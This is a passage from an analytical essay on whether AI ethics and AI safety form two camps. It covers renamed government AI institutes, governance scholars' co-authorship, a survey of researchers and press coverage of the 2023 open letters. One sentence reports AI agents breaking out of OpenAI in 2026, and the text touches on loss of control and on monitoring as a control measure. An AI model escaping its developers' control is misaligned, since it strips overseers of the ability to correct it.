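| Left out | Bias and freedom of speech | Bias and loss of control don't appear in its list of tasks |
| Kept | Testing for help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks | Its place in the standards agency NIST, voluntary agreements with AI companies, and tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, and partnerships with defence and cyber-security bodies | Assessing rivals' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and opposing foreign regulation of American technology |

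Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* rules out work on bias, then a few paragraphs later quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. His claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's original aim, quoted in eWeek, to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Kyle and Hogarth may still have been right about the daily work if the staff had never done much on bias.

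The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treats the UK institute's new tie to the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence. AI Now thinks this could itself endanger national security, because the models are vulnerable to attack. A leading AI ethics organisation was therefore making a security researcher's argument against a government that had just added "security" to the institute's name.

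The American change looks larger on paper. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025) sees a shift in focus from reducing long-term risk to speed and competition, and thinks an institution's name is never neutral. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the same core mission under a new name and credits its survival to support from both parties. The official list of tasks supports both readings in part. It still includes tests for dangerous capabilities, as MacKenzie would expect, but it also includes fighting foreign regulation, which Carvao's reading explains much better.

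An institute's new name is good evidence of which audience the government wanted to please at the time, but it can be a misleading guide to what the staff do. In Britain, officials were still raising loss of control, the most distinctive worry in AI safety, nearly two years after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. Ten days after Munich, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). On 30 November 2026 the institute published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by its two directors. That day The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody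 can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham said that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The new name may not be the reason bias was dropped. Bengio and colleagues also dropped it from the 2026 edition of their report, which still has "safety" in its title. People who work on catastrophic risk seem to leave bias out whether or not they call their work "safety".

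The British institute's new name also describes its work poorly if "security" means what researchers mean by it. The institute mostly tests whether a model could help somebody harm the public, which counts as safety under Qi and colleagues' rule. They note that their rule agreed with the definitions of safety and security that the institute's staff gave in 2024. Ministers used "security" to mean national security. A researcher who protects models from theft and an official who protects a country from its enemies can therefore both say they work on "AI security", though their jobs require different qualifications.

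### Who sees a new model first

The American government's most important decisions about AI testing in 2026 put the intelligence agencies ahead of CAISI. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only an advisory role, although it already had agreements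 with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before release.

The order rules out any mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and delayed the wider release until July. The administration settled the details of the voluntary scheme in early August but didn't publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that they were still secret in September.

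Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to refuse a "voluntary" request. Its author, Adam Conner, made the case again in October on the national-security site Lawfare. That article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists what the secrecy leaves unclear: the models covered, who has seen the rules, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) had also called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and its agreement with the left-leaning Center for American Progress gives the claim some weight. It is harder to say how often officials would hold a model back, since the two commonly cited cases happened within a month of each other.

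The question about foreign governments had already come up in practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite a September *Politico* report that the White House had asked the companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. It has no legal power to demand a model, so its testing before release depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as this episode showed, of Washington.

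In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as part of "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security, by which its analysts meant protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks. That definition covers only half of the order, whose central test measures how well a model can attack others. Three days after signing it, Trump signed a memorandum that requires the military and intelligence agencies to use AI that is "steerable, and controllable", which is close to what alignment researchers want. The officials have mostly changed the vocabulary and the agencies in charge. Reuters still called the finished scheme "safety tests" in its headline, though Rozen's report is about hacking.

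### Branch, community or label

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety treats security as a branch of safety. In 2021 he and three co-authors listed attacks on AI systems among the unsolved problems of machine-learning safety. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, was already known for presenting attacks on neural networks at security conferences. Matt Fredrikson, who published an early attack on private training data at a security conference in 2015, later worked with Hendrycks on a method for stopping models from producing harmful output. Such partnerships make practical sense because a safeguard that any determined user can remove doesn't protect anyone. Lin and colleagues, who insist on distinguishing safety from security, received part of their funding from a "Safety Science" award by the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

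Some people in security count safety as part of security, rather than the reverse. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now treats alignment, system safety and security as separate. None of these definitions is wrong, but people have tended to choose the one that makes their own field larger.

The case for treating security researchers as a separate community is that they had their own conferences, problems and methods, and were funded separately, before anyone argued about definitions. Qi and colleagues point out that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it. Robustness work is also missing from the papers that bridge ethics and safety, which suggests that people who defend models against attack can do their jobs without taking part in the dispute. However, security researchers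 are less separate than they were in 2013. Many of the best-known attack papers came out at general machine-learning conferences, and many younger researchers probably learned about jailbreaks and alignment in the same year from the same people.

Governments seem to like the word "security". Britain adopted it for its AI institute in 2025, Germany has since set up its own AI Security Institute, and in October 2026 the British institute got another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The word appeals to finance ministries and the armed forces, and it is also safer to use in Washington, where the administration attacks work on bias as censorship. Yet the United States chose "innovation" over "security" for its own institute's name, so a general preference among governments can't be the whole explanation.

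"Separate community" is the best of the three descriptions for the security researchers, though their community is now merging with the technical part of AI safety. For the institutes, "security" is mainly a label, and their work on loss of control belongs to AI safety. The national-security analysts are harder to place because they have their own employers, readers and questions, but the safety camp funds some of them.

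This evidence counts against the claim that the two camps cover everyone who matters. In June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency had the most say over which American models needed special treatment, and he belonged to neither the ethics community around FAccT nor the safety community around LessWrong.

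## Careers and joint authorship of governance scholars

Scholars of AI governance come mostly from law, policy and philosophy. Because they advise governments on which harms to regulate, they find it harder to avoid taking a view on the two camps than security researchers and trust and safety staff, who can do their jobs without one. Several publish on both present and catastrophic harms. Some have also written about the division itself, usually to say that people exaggerate it.

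### What they have said about the division

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against the division early, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and called it a mistake to treat the problems each one studies as disconnected. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, one of the founding institutions of AI safety.

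In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticized the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because people used them to mean four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A welfare algorithm already in use might deepen inequality for generations, which would make it near-term in the first sense and long-term in the second. This ambiguity also leads researchers to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

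Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were more interested in getting laws passed. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. In AI policy, both camps might back a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, the ethics camp to document discrimination and the safety camp to catch early signs of a system escaping control.

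Stix and Maas also warned that policymakers might come to see a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups, and that the political mood could turn before the field had achieved much. The mood in Washington did turn. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, Vice President J.D. Vance signalled a move from AI safety to AI opportunity in a speech in Paris in early 2025. The change of administration explains this better than quarrels among academics do, so the warning about timing has held up better than the warning about quarrelling.

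Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, approached the division from nearer the ethics side. They argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. A technical test of a medical chatbot checks its answers, while a sociotechnical study would also check whether the patients who use it have a doctor who could catch a mistake. That November Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford that brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

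The investor Mike Solana opposes a broader meaning of "safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he called the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd, because preventing human extinction is obviously different from getting an image generator to show a diverse set of people. The problems do differ, but Lazar and Nelson's argument was about how to study dangers, and it would apply to extinction too.

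Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, has tried to put both kinds of harm into one theory. She distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superhuman system, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms wear society down until it can't recover from a shock. If the accumulative kind is real, someone who works on disinformation or discrimination may be working on existential risk without meaning to. Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that merging the two communities or their philosophies may be neither feasible nor desirable, and they favour joint work on shared problems instead.

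Deborah Raji is the least conciliatory of the group. Raji worked with Joy Buolamwini on the August 2018 audit that repeated *Gender Shades* and later wrote *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) with three colleagues. They argue that debates about AI too often assume that the products work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the paper as an example of ethics research that rejects the safety camp's framing.

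### Who writes with whom

Joint authorship among these scholars is weaker evidence of contact between the camps than it seems, because five of the six people who wrote the three earliest texts worked at Oxford or Cambridge institutes that studied the long-run effects of technology. Cave directed Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Jess Whittlestone worked. Matthijs Maas was at Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, and Carina Prunkl was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The sixth, Charlotte Stix, was a doctoral student in Eindhoven who also coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI.

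The co-authors mostly came from neighbouring circles, and they already agreed that the division was overdrawn. None of the three texts has a co-author from the critical wing of AI ethics, which includes AI Now. The texts are better evidence that some of the academic wing of AI safety wanted to reach out than that anyone responded.

### Four researchers and three rules

Careers like these make it hard to assign people to camps by any rule. The table applies three rules to four of the scholars. One counts anyone with a paper at FAccT or AIES as an ethics researcher, and another classifies people by their employer's usual subject.

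The third rule classifies people by documents that carry their names. Open letters are little use for people who didn't sign, since they may have disliked the wording or never seen the letter. The contributor lists of the *International AI Safety Report* are more useful because people agreed to take part, and the rule counts these contributors as safety.

| Researcher | By venue | By employer | By name on the safety report |
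|---|---|---|---|
| Carina Prunkl | Ethics (AIES, 2020) | Safety (Future of Humanity Institute, 2020), then neither (Inria, a French computing institute, 2026) | Safety (lead writer, 2026) |
| Jess Whittlestone | Ethics (AIES, 2020) | Both (Leverhulme Centre, 2020) | Safety (informal reviewer, 2026) |
| Deborah Raji | Ethics (FAccT, 2022) | Ethics (Mozilla, 2024), then neither (University of California, Berkeley, 2025) | Safety (writing group, 2024 and 2025) |
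| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Ethics (FAccT, 2022) | Unclear (Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind) | Safety (writing group, 2026) |

The venue rule puts all four in ethics, and the report rule puts all four in safety. Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote the same AIES paper, but sorting them by their employers at the time would have put them in different camps. Raji's Berkeley affiliation is weak evidence for either camp, because Russell's alignment centre is there too. Funding is also weak evidence, since Schmidt Sciences funds both some of Kasirzadeh's work and research on AI security.

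None of these rules matches how Prunkl and Whittlestone described their own work. They said most of it concerned the medium-to-long-term effects of AI not much more advanced than what already existed, a topic they thought others had neglected.

Four hard cases can't show how often the rules conflict. Almost any sensible rule would easily place Buolamwini and Yudkowsky. But governments seek advice on both sets of harms from some of the people who are hardest to place, so a classification that can't place them wouldn't work when officials most want to use it.

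### The author list of the *International AI Safety Report*

The best-known document that people from both camps have produced together is *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which is in the table's last column. World leaders commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Raji was already in the writing group for the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 report credits 96 experts, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Raji and Sayash Kapoor were writers, and Nelson and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Russell.

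Most of those people are also listed in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. Prunkl was one of two lead writers, Kapoor, Kasirzadeh and Stix were in the writing group, and Nelson, Narayanan, Hinton and Russell were again senior advisers. Maas, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone reviewed it informally, so nearly everyone who wrote the bridging papers had some part in it.

Raji is missing from the 2026 list, but the rest of the list weakens the case for connecting that with the decision to drop bias from the report. Of the 28 people in the 2025 writing group, 13 wrote for the new edition, three became informal reviewers and 12 don't appear. The 12 include Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that language models use, a subject the new edition also dropped. But they also include Mantas Mazeika, a frequent co-author of Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. The list doesn't record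 why people left.

### Courtesy or agreement

A sceptic can say that a list like this shows only courtesy. Senior advisers comment on drafts, and the writers use the comments "where appropriate". The 2025 contributors said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and both editions have a disclaimer that separates the text from the views of any individual. Many of the 96 contributors have probably never spoken to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would recognise this as compartmentalised coexistence, in which each side states its priorities and nobody asks the awkward questions.

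There is some evidence that people did more than lend their names. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel in 2025, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that Ireland had objected to how early drafts treated human rights, and that the writers changed later versions in response. This is one participant's account, and he had reason to present his delegation as effective.

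Nelson and Narayanan stayed on as advisers for the 2026 edition, although it dropped the chapter on bias. If they had joined mainly to see that bias got a chapter, they had a good reason to leave. Perhaps they accepted the report's explanation, which leaves fairness, privacy and human rights to other assessments, such as that of a new United Nations panel. Or perhaps they thought they would have more influence by staying. Either way, they were willing to advise on a report about the risks of the most capable systems.

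Agreement matters less here than the objection assumes because, as Stix and Maas argue, people can support one document for different reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a real agreement even though its drafters disagreed about where rights come from. Joint work on the report is therefore reasonable evidence on the separation test, since prominent people from both camps do work on the same text. It is poor evidence about whether they worry about the same things, because nobody had to rank extinction against bias to take part.

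### A conference for both camps

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose name includes both camps, holds an annual conference for researchers, companies, non-profits and governments. Unlike FAccT and AIES, the conference attracts a substantial number of technical safety researchers. Bo and colleagues recruited most of the 93 people in their August 2026 survey through that year's conference, and interviewed 17 of the 93.

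Seventy-seven of the 93 named more than one area of research. The survey also asked everyone to rate four scenarios: programmers losing their skills to AI assistants, small languages dying out, human extinction caused by AI with the wrong goals, and biased AI in courts, medicine and hiring. On average, people rated biased decisions and extinction as greater risks than the other two. They thought biased decisions were much more likely to be happening already, with an average score of 3.07 out of 4, against 1.26 for extinction.

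Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in how serious they thought the risks were, which is the most important result for the two-camp picture. The technical group, which includes alignment researchers, and the sociotechnical group, which includes fairness researchers, ranked the dangers in much the same way. Governance researchers differed from both only in thinking the harms would come sooner. These results suggest that the camps don't have opposite worries, since one would then expect fairness researchers to dismiss extinction and alignment researchers to dismiss bias.

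But people who go to a conference on "safe and ethical" AI are those most likely to care about both. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is a marketing trick would probably not attend, and neither might one who thinks bias is a distraction. A researcher's discipline is also only a rough guide to their camp, and a sample of 93 is too small to rule out modest differences. The survey shows that a sizeable group of researchers doesn't fit the division into two camps, but not what share of either field they make up.

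The interviews are less positive about IASEAI. One governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Interviewees mostly thought the camps' goals were compatible and that the difficulty was in finding the right people and understanding their methods. A normative researcher wanted help from specialists in human-centred AI but found it hard to meet any, a problem that sharing a conference evidently doesn't solve.

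### Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor worked on both editions of the safety report, but their own position isn't a compromise between the camps. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of and that its effects will arrive over decades, not that it is unimportant.

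Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and the adoption of those products. A model might learn to read X-rays better than a radiologist in a single year, but hospitals would still have to test it, buy it, train staff, and settle who is liable when it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think these steps limit the speed of change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, but that doesn't by itself refute their claim about adoption.

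Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the safety camp's central story, in which a superhuman system escapes human control. They expect people to keep control through many ordinary measures, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, and not only by aligning its goals. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted parties, because that concentrates power and creates a single point of failure. The AI agents that broke out of OpenAI in 2026 are a problem for this view, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies had neglected the ordinary measures.

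Much of this would please an AI ethics audience, as would their earlier book against exaggerated claims, *AI Snake Oil*. They take bias, inequality and threats to democracy seriously. But unlike abolitionists, they expect AI to be very useful eventually and don't want to dismantle it. They also give a good deal of attention to accidents and misuse, which are standard subjects in AI safety. In a joint paper, Kapoor, Lazar and Noam Kolt argue that people will probably need open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that they don't have to depend on a company that may change its strategy.

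A survey about extinction alone would place Narayanan and Kapoor in the ethics camp, but a survey about refusing AI would not. They disagree with both camps about how fast AI will change the world and who will be able to steer it, which a list of their worries wouldn't show.

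## News coverage of the two-camp story

Most people who know of the two camps heard about them in the news, and some researchers think the coverage made the division worse. Bristow and colleagues write that traditional and social media both overstate the conflict, and they fear that people who believe the stereotypes will start to act them out. The dates don't fit the stronger claim that journalists created the division in 2023, when public interest in AI surged. The claim that coverage made it worse is harder to test but may well be true.

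### Before the pause letter

By January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were writing in a scientific journal about two seemingly separate communities. In December 2020, the month Timnit Gebru left Google, Eliezer Yudkowsky tweeted what Häggström calls a snide remark about people in "AI ethics".

The story reached a general audience in August 2022, seven months before the open letter usually credited with bringing it there. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) told readers of the news site Vox about one group that worries about privacy and bias and another that fears losing the ability to oversee more powerful systems. They are "deeply divided" in her headline, but she writes in the article that they often work on similar problems.

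In November Scott Aaronson made his remark about mutual contempt. A month later the blogger Scott Alexander urged people who want "less racist AI now" and people who fear "murderbots" to get on the same side, presumably because he had noticed a quarrel between them. Häggström quotes the passage with approval.

Piper's article probably introduced many readers to the idea of two factions, but scholars had written about it more than three years earlier, and the people involved were already arguing about it in public.

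### The letters and replies of 2023

The exchange that made the camps famous began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

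AI ethics researchers could have written parts of this letter. It warns of propaganda, job losses, machines that replace people and the loss of control of civilisation. The institute also asked for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media, new regulators and legal liability for harm. The letter's notes cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. The letter doesn't mention discrimination or the low-paid workers who label data.

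Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, answered the pause letter on 31 March. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In an extract reproduced by Axbom (2023), they describe the Future of Life Institute as "a longtermist organization" whose vision involves colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they say the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They blamed the companies that deploy ordinary machines, whereas the institute feared what powerful ones might do.

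In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Headline writers sharpened the exchange over the AI pause letter. Fox Business used "slam" and "fearmongering" in its headline, although the article quotes the researchers agreeing with parts of the letter. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* places all four researchers at DAIR, while Reuters places Mitchell at the AI company Hugging Face. This small mistake makes the four look like members of one organisation. Still, reporters didn't have to provoke the researchers, who had published their statement themselves.

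In May, after Geoffrey Hinton began warning the public about advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute asked people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who publishes at FAccT, and Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that it is "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world already feel. But the statement people signed doesn't mention those harms, and most newspaper readers would have seen only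 the statement.

Bender tweeted that people should worry about what companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) quoted the tweet, and its columnist also thought AI's slower effects on society were the bigger worry.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared a day after the statement and contains a better argument. It argues that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should close their data centres, and the researchers should try to get rid of the systems instead of making them safe. Most of them did neither, so they presumably didn't believe it, and a danger that isn't close may be important without being urgent. Dan Hendrycks had already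 given the safety side's answer in the press release, where he compared AI to pandemics, which hardly anyone thought about before COVID-19. He thought it wasn't too early to set up institutions for a danger that might still be distant.

In June more than 150 people connected with the FAccT conference, including Gebru, signed their own statement, which was politer than the one from the "Stochastic Parrots" four. They welcomed "the growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest, pointed out that their research had long anticipated its harms, and asked policymakers to use existing tools. When Alondra Nelson shared the statement, she said that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

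*Nature* was much blunter that month in its editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which made two objections to talk of doomsday. First, if governments think AI is all-powerful, they will race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, such talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that critics like these wanted to push the subject aside or into the distant future.

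*Nature*'s editors were not reporting on a quarrel here. They had joined it, and their headline told one side to stop talking.

In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) defended the safety side's fears in their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, but thought people should also talk about present harms.

The pause letter and the extinction statement did not attack anyone in AI ethics, and their organisers gave some attention to present harms. The replies from AI ethics criticised the AI safety side's fears, motives and funders. Häggström had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but he found that calls to "back away from the limelight" came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety.

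This asymmetry arose partly because the safety side published first, with famous signatories, and a reply has to mention what it replies to. Leaving somebody out can also be an insult. One grievance that Bristow and colleagues collected from AI ethics is that safety researchers disregard the field's expertise, and a letter that cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper without mentioning discrimination is a fair example.

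### What the guides to the factions list

Journalists and columnists soon began writing guides for readers who couldn't tell the groups apart. If the press had invented the two camps, most of these guides should list two.

| Guide | Groups it lists |
|---|---|
| Piper, August 2022 | ethicists, alignment researchers |
| Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), March 2023 | critics worried about killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy, national security |
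| *Washington Post* guide, reprinted as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), April 2023 | AI safety, AGI believers, doomers, ethicists |
| Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023), June 2023 | people warding off doomsday, people who want AI built as fast as possible, firm critics of the industry |
| *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, September 2023 | doomsayers, reformers, warriors |
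| Column in Prospect, early 2024 | doomers, accelerationists |

The *Washington Post* uses "AGI believers" for people excited about artificial general intelligence and "warriors" for those who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China.

Only the people who fear that AI will destroy humanity appear in all six pieces. The ethics camp appears in five, although Semafor includes only the camp's concerns because it sorts worries rather than people. The *Prospect* column omits the camp, probably because the columnist speaks for it. The column ends by calling for more attention to the people AI systems leave out.

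Guides differ even on who belongs to the extinction group. The *Washington Post* separates AI safety researchers, who want to build advanced AI carefully, from doomers such as Yudkowsky, who think building it will kill everyone. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's three-factions essay groups Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the rest of AI safety together as doomsayers.

Sam Altman of OpenAI is harder still to place. Four of the guides name him. The *Washington Post* lists his company among the AGI believers. Schneier and Sanders class him as a warrior, who asks for regulation that targets criminals and terrorists but would also hold back smaller rivals. *Prospect* describes him as the chief executive at the centre of a fight between doomers and accelerationists. He had also signed the extinction statement, which would make him a doomsayer by that rule. The guides cover the same period of about twelve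 months, but they would fail the assignment test on him.

Most of the writers also had a side, so their guides aren't neutral, though that doesn't make them wrong. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers. One of Semafor's two writers blamed a small, rich group of effective altruists for the most extreme warnings. The other thought that if superhuman AI is near, every other concern becomes secondary, though he saw no specific evidence that it is. Justen, whose employer gets money from the main funder of AI safety, first wrote the later guide to the "AI tribes" as a talk for new AI journalists.

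NPR's guide, which McQue wrote in September 2026, features a different mix of people from the 2023 guides. Her summary refers to "a range of competing voices and ideologies", and the picture above the article shows six people. Gebru and Hinton represent the earlier two-camp argument, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also appear. The other two are David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Bannon. None of the 2023 guides had a group for the American right.

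The term "AI safety" had already become political in Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), where its meaning depends on who uses it. The article starts with a resignation from OpenAI and features no ethics researchers.

Journalists changed which two camps they described as the news changed. After the open letters of 2023, they wrote about ethics and safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November and then took him back, they wrote about doomers and accelerationists. Reporters covering an event with two parties usually describe two camps, while those who try to map the whole field tend to find three to five.

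Debate formats can also affect how the camps appear. The Munk Debate in June 2023 needed two teams for its motion on whether AI threatens human existence. It paired Yann LeCun, whom Häggström considers an accelerationist, with the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell, and Bengio with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Häggström calls the pairing of LeCun and Mitchell awkward. They agreed that extinction was unlikely, but anyone who saw only the teams might have concluded that AI ethics and the technology industry were allies.

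### What a count of stories would need

Finding out what ordinary coverage was like would require a content analysis, since famous letters and guides can't show this. Researchers would draw a random sample of news stories, starting well before 2023. Two people would then independently apply a fixed rule to mark whether each story describes two opposed groups and whether it quotes a member of one against the other. If the share of such stories jumped in April 2023 and stayed high, while AI researchers' own writing grew no more hostile, that would be good evidence that the press exaggerated the division.

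News stories that describe a clash over the risks of AI are more fairly compared with researchers' social media posts than with their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 0.9% of research papers as confrontational, so if 30% of stories about AI risks were to describe a clash, a comparison with papers would make the coverage look badly exaggerated.

The best numbers Häggström found come from a 2023 study by Grunewald, which tracked several proxies for attention to AI ethics and funding for it through that spring's surge of stories about extinction. AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year, but interest in all AI topics was also rising, so the extinction stories may have had little to do with it. The study did not measure whether reporters portrayed AI ethics as at war with AI safety.

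Critics disagree about what the press gets wrong. Bristow and colleagues think the media pull the two groups too far apart. Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, complains of "credulous, breathless coverage" of existential risk, and of a public debate that mixes up speculative future danger with present harms. Both could be right about different stories, but that would be hard to check without a count.

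### The "false binary"

Bristow and colleagues make the most careful case against the two-camp story. They accept that the two groups disagree, above all about uncontrollable AI, but they call the binary false because they think the people who work on AI do not divide into the two stereotypes.

Their main reason is that people disagree on many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies is bad for democracy. A person's answers may match their camp, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. The camps don't match political loyalties either, since the left and the right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. They also list groups the story leaves out, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and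 most of the world's population.

They add that the two camps agree on a good deal. Both distrust technology companies' commitments, want regulation, often support the same proposals, and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to reverse.

Bristow and colleagues worry about the binary because of research on political conflict. When every disagreement falls along the same division, people lose what they call "surprising validators". For example, an auditor of hiring software who worries about losing control of AI can persuade colleagues who would never listen to Yudkowsky. But fewer auditors will voice that worry once everyone assumes that auditors don't share it.

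They think the press has reasons to spread fear of extinction, because it is dramatic and attracts readers, and pessimists tend to sound clever. That explains why the media might often cover doom, but it explains less well why journalists would exaggerate a quarrel between two groups of researchers.

The guides mostly support the main argument, because four of the six list more than two groups. The claim about exaggeration has much less support. Bristow and colleagues draw heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, so they describe the public argument without comparing it with anything. They also withheld seven of their references to protect individuals and avoid focusing on single incidents. That is considerate, but both references for objections to building bridges are among the seven. Bristow and colleagues write that the people who object are a minority, but readers can't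 judge how strong or common the objections are.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement

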